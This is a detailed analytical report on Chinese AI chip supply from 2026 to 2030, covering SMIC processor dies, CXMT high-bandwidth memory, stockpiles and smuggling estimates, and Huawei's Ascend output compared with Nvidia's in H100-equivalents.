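Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is expected to have 7nm capacity of several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. A capacity of 5,000 would add 8% to SMIC's if SMIC's is 60,000, or 25% if it is 20,000. The chip designer Biren is among the companies reportedly considering the new line, according to domain-b's *China's No. 2 chipmaker prepares 7nm process as Beijing pushes semiconductor self-reliance*.

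Hua Hong may expand faster than SMIC did because it doesn't have to develop the process itself. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that SMIC is licensing N+3 and its predecessor to Hua Hong on government orders. Hua Hong would still need the machines and production experience, and its first wafers will probably have lower yields than SMIC's.

### The dies from TSMC

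Until recently, much of Huawei's AI output used dies made by TSMC rather than by Chinese factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, while Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate of more than 2 million. TSMC's official customer for the dies was a Chinese company called Sophgo, but reverse engineering showed that they matched those in Huawei's 910B. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. It maintains that it followed the rules.

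The price of the wafers gives a rough check on the larger number. Epoch AI estimates that they were worth about $500 million. If each wafer cost $10,000, that would be 50,000 wafers with room for 4 million dies, and 2.9 million good dies would mean a yield of about 72%. That yield is plausible for TSMC, whose 7-nanometre process was several years old by then.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months, by about June 2026. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its remaining foreign stockpile during 2026. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and that its 2025 chips contained nearly 1.5 million dies. Allowing for packages that failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million dies over the two years. Even if SMIC had supplied none of them, about 400,000 TSMC dies would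 have been left for 2026. Any dies that SMIC did supply would have made the stock last longer, so the June estimate is probably somewhat early.

Huawei's 2025 output is a poor baseline for projecting domestic production because it relied partly on stockpiled dies. Once the stockpile is gone, SMIC has to make enough dies to replace them before total output can grow.

TSMC may still be indirectly helping Ascend production. Patel and colleagues believe that shell companies have continued to order Huawei's network switches and server processors from TSMC. If SMIC had to make those too, it would have fewer wafers for Ascend dies.

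### What the lithography machines allow

Lithography machines print with light, and shorter wavelengths can make finer patterns. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. In 2018, the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block their sale to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which work at 193 nanometres.

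A DUV machine can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure. To get finer lines, the factory coats the sides of each line with a thin film and then removes the original, which leaves two lines where there was one. One round of this reduces the spacing to about 40 nanometres, and a second can bring it close to 20.

Ahmad and Wagner cut open a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 and found that its finest wires were 32.5 nanometres apart. That is too close for one round of doubling, so SMIC must be using two. The same layer on TSMC's comparable N6 process has a spacing of about 40 nanometres and needs only one round.

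Each extra round of patterning adds steps and often masks, the stencils that carry the pattern. It also occupies machines for longer, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers. Every layer has to line up with the ones below it, so extra steps create more chances for an error that ruins the die. The export controls on lithography therefore reduce both the number of wafers and the yield, even though SMIC has matched the density of TSMC's N6.

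That density, 113 million transistors per square millimetre, is about half of what TSMC offers on the process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. N6 belongs to TSMC's 7-nanometre family, though some people call N+3 a 5-nanometre process. Ahmad and Wagner think a successor, N+4, could reach 138 million, on a par with TSMC's 5-nanometre process. SMIC would probably need the double round of patterning on two more layers to get there. Ahmad and Wagner expect the step to N+4 to be harder than the last one and to leave less margin for error. After N+4, SMIC would have to move some of the wiring to the back of the wafer.

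A density gain of about 20% is small compared with the performance increase Huawei plans. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to use N+4, and Huawei says it will have four times the performance of the 950. If performance rises in line with the number of transistors, each 970 will need about 3.3 times as much processor silicon as the 950 (4 ÷ 1.2), or nearly seven dies of 400 square millimetres. Making 1.5 million 970s a year would take roughly 13,000 to 21,000 wafers a month at the same two defect densities as before. SMIC could manage that with a capacity of 80,000 wafers a month but would struggle with 20,000, so uncertainty about its capacity matters more for 2028 than for 2026.

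SMIC can keep expanding with DUV machines for now. Patel and colleagues note that ASML may still sell China a DUV machine that can make 7-nanometre chips, and that Chinese factories have stockpiled other tools whenever Japan and the Netherlands were slow to match American rules. Proposals for tighter tool controls aim to limit this expansion.

### A Chinese EUV machine

China has built a prototype EUV lithography machine, but it is unlikely to add many dies before 2030. According to TrendForce (2025), Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had finished the machine early that year. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

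The optics are the hardest part to copy. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* reports that only the German company Zeiss can make mirrors that are precise enough, and that the Shenzhen team has been salvaging some components from older machines and buying others through middlemen. Salvaged parts may be enough for a prototype, but a factory needs many identical machines that run all day.

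Both dates in the Reuters report are for a first working chip. Mass production would come later, because the team would still have to make the machine reliable and SMIC would have to develop a process around it. Epoch AI judged in September 2026 that China probably wouldn't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Even if the government met its 2028 target, only one or two years would remain to build more machines and equip a factory, so a projection to 2030 can treat early EUV production as a small upside risk.

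## The supply of high-bandwidth memory

Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are scarcer than processor dies. Huawei has so far relied mostly on a stockpile of foreign HBM, which is nearly gone. Its output in 2027 and later will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker.

### How a wafer becomes a stack

HBM starts as DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers and servers. The manufacturer etches vertical holes through a DRAM wafer, fills them with metal, thins the wafer to tens of micrometres and cuts it into dies. It then bonds eight or more dies on top of one another. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, model the losses for CXMT's eight-layer stacks of HBM3, a generation that the leading makers have already moved past:

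1. About 35% of the memory dies on a wafer work.
2. About 70% of the stacks made from good dies work.
3. Multiplying the two gives an overall yield of about 25%.

A yield of 70% over eight layers means each layer succeeds about 96% of the time. At that rate, 59% of twelve-layer stacks and 49% of sixteen-layer stacks would work. Taller stacks hold more memory, but Wang and colleagues think CXMT is still struggling even with eight layers.

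Huawei then loses more stacks when it joins them to the processor, because a failed package can waste eight good stacks. Each finished 910C uses ten stacks on average if 80% of packages work, and more than eleven if 70% do.

### The foreign stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between 2 December 2024, when the US announced its controls, and the compliance deadline. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western AI chipmakers, so it had memory to sell.

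By their calculation, 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. That figure is 13 million divided by eight stacks per chip, so it assumes every package works. The stockpile would be enough for 1.3 million chips at an 80% packaging yield and 1.1 million at 70%.

Epoch AI estimates how much was left at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks of 16 gigabytes (GB) each.
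2. In late 2024 and 2025, it made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs.
3. At an 80% packaging yield, those chips used 7.6 million stacks.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks could make 280,000 more 910Cs.

That is less than half of the previous year's 910C production, so the stockpile was likely to run out during 2026. The exact remainder is much less certain, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei had received the whole stockpile, it would have had enough memory left for 540,000 chips. With 80% of the stockpile and a packaging yield of 70%, it would have had enough left for only 150,000.

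Epoch AI raises its estimate to 430,000 because it thinks some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which would have left more of the stockpile unused. Huawei can use the stockpile to keep making the 910C, but not its successor, the 950DT, which needs faster memory and at least 24 GB per stack.

### How many stacks CXMT made in 2026

Forecasts of CXMT's 2026 HBM output differ by more than a factor of three. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks. Grunewald's median forecast is about 7 million, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 18.6 million.

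Epoch AI expects CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, to supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. Each chip has four stacks, so Huawei would need 1.2 million stacks at an 80% packaging yield. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. CXMT would then produce about 1.4 million stacks.

The table converts each estimate to chips at a packaging yield of 70%, as if all the stacks went into a single model.

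| Estimate of CXMT's 2026 output | Stacks | Ascend 910Cs (eight stacks) | Ascend 950DTs (four stacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, implied | 1.4 million | 120,000 | 245,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2.0 million | 175,000 | 350,000 |
| Grunewald, low end | 2.5 million | 220,000 | 440,000 |
| Grunewald, median | 7.0 million | 610,000 | 1.2 million |
| Grunewald, high end | 18.6 million | 1.6 million | 3.3 million |

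Patel and colleagues themselves convert 2 million stacks to between 250,000 and 300,000 910Cs, which again leaves out packaging losses.

Much of the spread could come from timing. CXMT was expanding so quickly that its capacity at the end of 2026 is a poor guide to its output during the year. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the forecast capacity only in December, and that it takes five months to go from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. Together these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM by three quarters. Without them, the implied number of stacks would rise from 1.4 million to 5.6 million, not far from Grunewald's median.

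News from late 2026 favours the lower estimates. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by 25 November. "In volume" is vague, but 7 million stacks would surely qualify, and even the estimate of 1.4 million may be too high. Huawei was shipping chips with HBM at the time but did not name the supplier, so the memory could have come from CXMT, XMC or abroad.

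### The planned expansion

Most projections of Chinese HBM use a SemiAnalysis forecast that Wang and colleagues set out in June 2026. The first three columns below come from that forecast, and Huawei's share comes from Epoch AI. The last column is an estimate of how many HBM wafers go into the chips finished each year, assuming a five-month lag and steady growth between the year-end figures.

| Year | CXMT's wafers per month at year-end | Of which for HBM | HBM share | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | HBM wafers in the year's finished chips |
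|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% | – | – |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% | 75% | 110,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% | 70% | 385,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% | 730,000 |

Monthly HBM capacity a little more than triples from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028, but the number of wafers in finished chips rises more than sixfold, because the lag delays most of the output from the 2026 expansion until 2027. Better yields would raise the number of usable stacks further. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese factories in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028.

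Huawei's share falls because Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are increasing production of their own AI chips. The percentages are assumptions, and the government could change the actual shares by deciding which designers get memory first. A lower share for Huawei would not reduce China's total output much, since rivals would use the memory instead.

CXMT has a strong financial reason to expand HBM production more slowly. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as much memory as a wafer of HBM, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it also earns CXMT a much higher margin. The AI boom has widened that gap in margins. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) cites an estimate that DRAM prices rose 50% in the last quarter of 2025, largely because the leading manufacturers had shifted production to HBM. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026, earned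 almost entirely on ordinary DRAM.

The SemiAnalysis forecast assumes that the Chinese government will push CXMT to make more HBM than the company would choose to. Such pressure seems likely given the shortage, but assuming it makes the forecast partly a guess about politics. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that CXMT could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half its wafers, so the number of wafers is not a hard limit.

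### Checking the expansion against recent reports

CXMT has made progress in 2026, but later than it planned. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that the company had delayed its HBM3 to the second half of the year. Wang and colleagues thought it might skip HBM3 and go straight to the faster HBM3E, which customers would want by 2027. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first to report that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. This was trial production, and mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

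The best evidence on CXMT's yields is Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Two people familiar with the plans said in late October that 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

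These yields match the 25% that Wang and colleagues assumed for HBM3. Wang and colleagues expected a lower yield for HBM3E. But it is unclear whether the 20% to 30% covers the whole process or only the memory dies. If it covers only the dies, and 70% of the stacks built from them work, the overall yield would be 14% to 21%.

The schedule is a bigger risk to the forecast than the yields. A wafer that CXMT started in November 2026 would end up in a finished chip in about April 2027, so the new HBM3E can contribute very little to Huawei's 2026 output. If the whole expansion runs six months late, the number of HBM wafers in chips finished in 2027 falls by nearly 40%, from 385,000 to about 235,000, and the number for 2028 falls by about a quarter.

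CXMT's plan to list on the Shanghai stock exchange is weak evidence against the forecast of a rapid HBM expansion. Regulators were completing their review in June 2026. CXMT planned to spend the 29.5 billion yuan ($4.1 billion) from the listing on upgrading its production lines and on DRAM technology and research, and Wang and colleagues found no HBM project in the prospectus. But CXMT made a net profit of $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, so it could pay for HBM equipment without the listing. Better DRAM lines would also make better dies for HBM.

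Access to tools looks like a smaller obstacle than yield. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on a trade blacklist, which had not happened by September 2025. They add that the company could still buy advanced tools from Japanese suppliers for making the vertical connections. The best machines for bonding HBM3 layers are restricted, but older ones can bond them more slowly at little extra cost. According to Epoch AI's list of stacking tools, US controls cover the machines that fill the vertical holes with metal, but not those that cut the dies or inspect the bonds.

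CXMT has also kept improving its ordinary memory without extreme ultraviolet lithography. In September 2026, it announced that its fifth-generation DRAM process was in mass production, according to *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production* (Zhang and Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The first products are for phones and other portable electronics. HBM dies are larger and must meet stricter requirements, so success with phone memory doesn't show that CXMT can use the process for HBM.

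Huawei plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More pins let a stack move more data at once, which could make up for slower signalling on each pin. The design would not increase the number of stacks produced, and could reduce it if the stacks proved harder to manufacture.

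### Scenarios for 2030

Epoch AI cites analysts who expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030, and estimates that the share of that capacity used for HBM could rise above 30%. Together, these increases would give CXMT roughly ten times its HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Other companies, including XMC, JHICC and Swaysure, would add to that. The table applies a 30% HBM share to four levels of DRAM capacity and compares the results with 33,000 wafers a month, the forecast for CXMT and XMC at the end of 2026.

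| Scenario for the end of 2030 | DRAM wafers per month | HBM wafers per month | Growth from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT alone, adding 80,000 a year after 2028 | 660,000 | 198,000 | 6× |
| CXMT alone, tripling from end of 2026 | 1.05 million | 315,000 | 10× |
| All Chinese makers, a high published estimate | 1.4 million | 420,000 | 13× |
| All Chinese makers, Epoch AI's optimistic case | 2 million | 600,000 | 18× |

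Wang and colleagues expect the three leading manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, to have a combined capacity of about 1.7 million DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2026. The optimistic case is very optimistic because it would require China to exceed that total in four years.

Even tripling CXMT's capacity would be hard. If it reaches 500,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, it would have to add 275,000 in each of 2029 and 2030, more than three times its expected pace from 2026 to 2028. Its Shanghai site may eventually have room for more than 400,000, but factories take years to build and equip. Unless CXMT builds much faster, the first row is the most realistic. CXMT could still raise HBM output by using a larger share of its capacity for it, but that would leave less for phone and computer memory.

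### Smuggled memory

Domestic HBM accounts for only a small part of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Remaining stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

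About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign HBM, most of it from a stockpile Huawei can use only once. To keep making as many chips in 2027, Huawei would need more domestic HBM, more smuggled HBM or more chips that don't use HBM.

Wang and colleagues believe that some Chinese companies still obtain HBM3 through foreign offices or partner companies in third countries. Intermediaries also appear to ship partly assembled modules that don't count as finished AI chips. The buyer can then remove the HBM and attach it to a Chinese processor.

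The amount of smuggled HBM is very hard to estimate. Epoch AI uses the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products that have allegedly helped smuggle HBM. It treats revenue above their usual level as sales of smuggled memory, divides by an assumed price of $15 per GB, and assigns 80% of the result to Huawei. The resulting estimate is 150,000 extra 910Cs for 2025 and 80,000 950DTs for 2026. At an 80% packaging yield, those chips correspond to about $450 million of smuggled memory in 2025 and $180 million in 2026.

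This method could overestimate or underestimate smuggling. The two companies' revenue might have risen for legitimate reasons, especially when memory prices were climbing everywhere. The assumed price may also be too low, since Reuters' sources said that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more. At $45, the 2025 estimate would fall from 150,000 chips to 50,000. But the method doesn't count smuggling through anyone else. Patel and colleagues thought the flow through these two companies had stopped by September 2025 but that other routes might exist. Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative and treats it as a scenario.

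Smuggling is also hard to expand. The three leading manufacturers can sell all the HBM they make to legal customers, which Wang and colleagues think gives them even less reason to risk breaking the controls. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times Huawei's domestic supply in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per GB, and calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

The memory shortage has already raised Huawei's prices. In September 2026 the quoted price of a 950DT card rose above 250,000 yuan ($37,255), 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon and two smaller designers raised prices by similar amounts. The new price is almost double the $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed for the 950DT, at which it matched Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. At the new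 price it offers only about half as much, although the Chinese price is for a complete card.

### The Ascend 950PR

Huawei also gets around the shortage by building chips without HBM. The 950PR has the same processor dies as the 950DT, but its memory is probably close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones. Epoch AI infers this from the chip's low bandwidth and from a purported photograph, in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. The memory may be a custom design by CXMT.

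The 950PR has 128 GB of memory, as much as the 910C, but its bandwidth is only 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 3.2 for the 910C and 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, and it should do that nearly as fast as the 950DT. When writing answers for a few users at a time, it would run at about 40% of the 950DT's speed.

The difference disappears once each chip handles enough simultaneous requests for arithmetic to become the limit. By the calculation used earlier for the H20, that takes about 125 requests on the 950DT and about 310 on the 950PR at 8-bit precision, ignoring the memory traffic for each conversation. An operator with enough users could therefore make good use of the 950PR, but each user would wait longer for an answer. The two chips count as equal in H100-equivalents, which measure only arithmetic.

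Patel and colleagues think slower memory is unsuitable for serving models at scale or for training leading language models with modern reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the results. That may be too pessimistic for a data centre that uses 950PRs to read prompts and 950DTs to write answers. The 950PR therefore reduces the dependence on HBM, but the 950DTs would still need it.

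Accepting lower bandwidth in the 950PR also lets Huawei equip more than twice as many chips with memory from the same scarce wafers. The 750,000 950PRs planned for 2026 need about 96 million GB of memory. HBM yields less than a third as much memory per wafer, so the same wafers would make at most 32 million GB of HBM, enough for about 330,000 950DTs with 96 GB each before packaging losses.

Huawei's published plans through 2029 do not repeat this choice, according to Epoch AI, though a continued shortage could change them. More efficient models could also make slower memory more useful, but they would help Nvidia's customers too.

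## Chinese chip output converted into compute, 2026 to 2030

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make AI chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s that year, a little under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Huawei figure includes chips with foreign memory, which Huawei can't count on getting again, and leaves out chips from every other Chinese designer.

Epoch AI estimates that each of the two versions of the Ascend 950 is equivalent to about half an H100. The older 910C is equivalent to about 0.77 of an H100, based on ChinaTalk's totals.

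| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling | 430,000 | 0.77 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| **All** | | **1,500,000** | **0.58** | **870,000** |

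The total is slightly below Epoch AI's figure of 880,000, probably because Epoch AI rates the 910C a little higher. Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips, four times as many as Huawei, and they average 3.9 H100e each, which makes them nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei produces only 6% as much compute as Nvidia.

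Huawei's compute is growing more slowly than its chip count, because the 950 has a lower rating than the chip it replaces. Patel and colleagues counted 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, at about a third of an H100 each, the year's output was roughly 550,000 H100e. The number of chips therefore rises by almost 90% in 2026, and compute by about 60%.

Shipments so far fit the estimate reasonably well. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to data from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 60% more in the second half than in the first. Its shipments seem to have risen by a similar proportion from the first half of 2025 to the second.

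### The 1% figure

Epoch AI also gives a much lower estimate, which counts only chips with Chinese-made HBM. By that count, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The 2026 figure is the 240,000 950DTs in the table, or about 0.5% of Nvidia's output. The 2028 figure is just under 1 million H100e, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

The 1% figure is meant to show what Huawei could sustain without the stockpile or smuggling. It is probably too low, because it leaves out the 950PR, whose memory also seems to be Chinese. With the 950PR included, Huawei's 2026 output without foreign memory is about 500,000 H100e, or 2.2% of Nvidia's.

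For 2027, the loss of the stockpile could roughly cancel out the growth in Chinese HBM. A rough calculation, using the wafer forecast from the previous section, goes like this:

1. Chips finished in 2027 contain 3.5 times as many wafers' worth of Chinese HBM as in 2026, but Huawei's share falls from 75% to 70%. Its output with Chinese HBM rises from 121,000 to about 400,000 H100e.
2. Another 750,000 950PRs add 379,000.
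3. The same amount of smuggled HBM as in 2026 adds 40,000.

Huawei's total for 2027 is about 810,000 H100e, slightly less than in 2026. If the HBM expansion runs six months late, the total falls to about 660,000. Better memory yields or more 950PRs would raise both numbers. If Nvidia's output grew at a steady rate between Epoch AI's figures for 2026 and 2028, it would be about 48 million H100e in 2027, and Huawei's total would be 1.4% to 1.7% of that.

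### Why more memory doesn't close the gap

Epoch AI splits the gap in compute from Chinese HBM into two factors that multiply together, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the compute it pairs with each gigabyte. The same method works for memory bandwidth.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9.1× |
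| **Total compute** | **about 200×** | **about 100×** |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71×** | **32×** |

Huawei's disadvantage shrinks almost sevenfold in memory but only halves in compute. Nvidia is moving to chips that do far more arithmetic with about the same amount of memory, while Huawei is increasing memory faster than compute. Epoch AI assumes 96 gigabytes (GB) of memory for the 950DT in 2026. The Ascend 960, the main chip for 2028, is twice as fast but has three times the memory (288 GB in Huawei's published plan), so its compute per gigabyte is a third lower.

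Huawei could therefore narrow the gap by putting less memory in each chip. If each 960 had 144 GB, the same HBM would supply twice as many chips, or about 2 million H100e in 2028. SMIC would have to make twice as many processor dies, and Epoch AI warns that using less memory per chip could make die production the bottleneck.

Nvidia's 2028 figure also depends on how much memory each chip has. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra, which it expects to be Nvidia's main chip that year, will have 256 GB. Early reports gave it a terabyte, while more recent ones go as low as 192 GB. Because Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output from its HBM supply, a terabyte per chip would cut that output to about a quarter and put Huawei at roughly 4% instead of 1%. Even at the extremes of its intervals, Epoch AI still finds a gap of more than twentyfold.

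Huawei compares better with Nvidia in memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model is generating answers, than in compute. Its chips with Chinese HBM have as much bandwidth as 300,000 H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, or 1.4% and 3.2% of Nvidia's totals. Including the 950PRs, 910Cs and smuggled HBM raises the 2026 figure to about 1.15 million H100s, roughly 5.5% of Nvidia's total, compared with 4% for compute.

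### The optimistic case for 2030

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, with 2 million DRAM wafers a month, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e of compute in 2030. This assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications. Epoch AI guesses that the 980 will be twice as fast as the 970 and have 384 GB of memory. The total is equivalent to 3.0 to 4.5 million chips at about 4 H100e each.

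Epoch AI compares Huawei's projected output in 2030 with Nvidia's in 2028 and gets 12% to 18%. This shows that Huawei would still be far behind if Nvidia's output stopped growing after 2028, but it is not a forecast of the 2030 ratio. In the same model, Nvidia's output more than quadruples between 2026 and 2028. If it did so again by 2030, Huawei's output would be 3% to 4% of Nvidia's, about the same as now. If Nvidia's output only doubled, Huawei's would be 6% to 9% of it.

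The scenario would also need many processor dies. Making 1.5 million 970s a year would take 13,000 to 21,000 wafers a month, by the calculation in the section on dies. A 980 that doubled the 970's speed on the same process would need about twice as much silicon, so making 3.0 to 4.5 million of them a year would take 52,000 to 126,000 wafers a month. SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2026 was probably between 20,000 and 60,000 wafers a month, and some of that has to go to phone processors and other companies' chips. A denser process would help, but more memory alone wouldn't get Huawei to 12 million H100e.

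If Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which Epoch AI thinks implausible, it would make chips equivalent to about 11 million H100s that year, or 11% of Nvidia's output.

### The Council on Foreign Relations' ratios

An earlier, broadly comparable projection appears in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, after Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales. It puts Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures come from a deliberately aggressive case, with twice as many Huawei chips as in McGuire's median case.

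| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, aggressive case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

In the median case, the share starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. For 2025, however, later estimates are closer to the aggressive case. McGuire described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimates, and Epoch AI now uses the same number.

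The two projections agree on about 4% for 2026 partly by luck, because the differences between their output figures mostly cancel. McGuire's 2 million chips, half 910Cs and half 950s, come to about 1.3 million H100e, almost 50% more than Epoch AI's total. If that is 4% of Nvidia's output, Nvidia would have to make about 32 million H100e, which is also well above Epoch AI's figure.

McGuire's 2027 ratio now looks less accurate. Four million 950s would provide about 2 million H100e, so a 2% ratio implies around 100 million for Nvidia, which Epoch AI doesn't expect until 2028. Nvidia's densest Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly been delayed to that year. McGuire also assumed that Huawei would sell only 950s in 2027, but Huawei has since moved up the launch of the 960. Both changes would raise the percentage for a given number of Huawei chips. But Huawei doesn't appear able to make 4 million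 chips unless it finds much more memory.

### The other Chinese designers

IDC's data can be used to estimate the compute from Chinese designers that Huawei-only ratios leave out. Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 34% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, so the whole market was about 2 million chips. The table converts the leading Chinese designers' market shares to compute. It uses the average 2026 rating for Huawei and, for the others, the ratings implied by ChinaTalk's count of chips sold through 2025.

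| Designer | Share of shipments | Chips, first half of 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 | 0.58 | 332,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 140,000 | 0.15 | 21,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | 100,000 | 0.26 | 26,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | 80,000 | 0.13 | 10,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | 60,000 | 0.17 | 10,000 |

The four smaller designers shipped two-thirds as many chips as Huawei but only a fifth as much compute. Their share of compute is probably underestimated, since their newer chips should be faster than the ones in ChinaTalk's count. Companies not listed here hold 19% of the market. If they were all Chinese designers with chips of about 0.18 H100e each, like Enflame's and Iluvatar's, they would add compute equal to another fifth of Huawei's.

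If other Chinese designers add 20% to 40% to Huawei's 880,000 H100e in 2026, China's designers will produce 1.06 to 1.23 million H100e in total, or 4.6% to 5.4% of Nvidia's output. In ChinaTalk's cumulative figures through 2025, the other designers add 29% to Huawei's total, which is within the 20% to 40% range.

A comparison that includes the other Chinese designers should also include Nvidia's American competitors. McGuire estimates that Google's AI chips alone provided 34% as much compute as Nvidia's in 2025. With all designers included, the ratio of Chinese to American compute is probably no higher than the ratio of Huawei's to Nvidia's. McGuire's figure for Cambricon, 12% of Huawei's compute, is less useful because it compares Cambricon's sales target for 2026 with Huawei's output in 2025. Against McGuire's aggressive case for Huawei in 2026, it would be about 6%. At its first-half pace,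 Cambricon would also ship only about 200,000 chips in 2026, short of its 300,000 target.

IDC's market shares are a poor guide to compute. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC didn't specify which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include the B200 and B300. If they were all B200s, they would provide 1.7 million H100e, but if they were all export-compliant graphics cards, they would provide at most about 200,000. Weaker cards probably make up a good part of Nvidia's shipments, because the reported 44% fall implies that it shipped about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025. That number is hard to explain with H20s, since Nvidia sold only 1.5 million of them in total.

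### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei plans to roughly double the speed of its chips each year from 2027. The specifications below come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and the newer dates come from Huawei's September 2026 conference.

| Chip | Launch planned in 2025 | Launch planned in September 2026 | H100e | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
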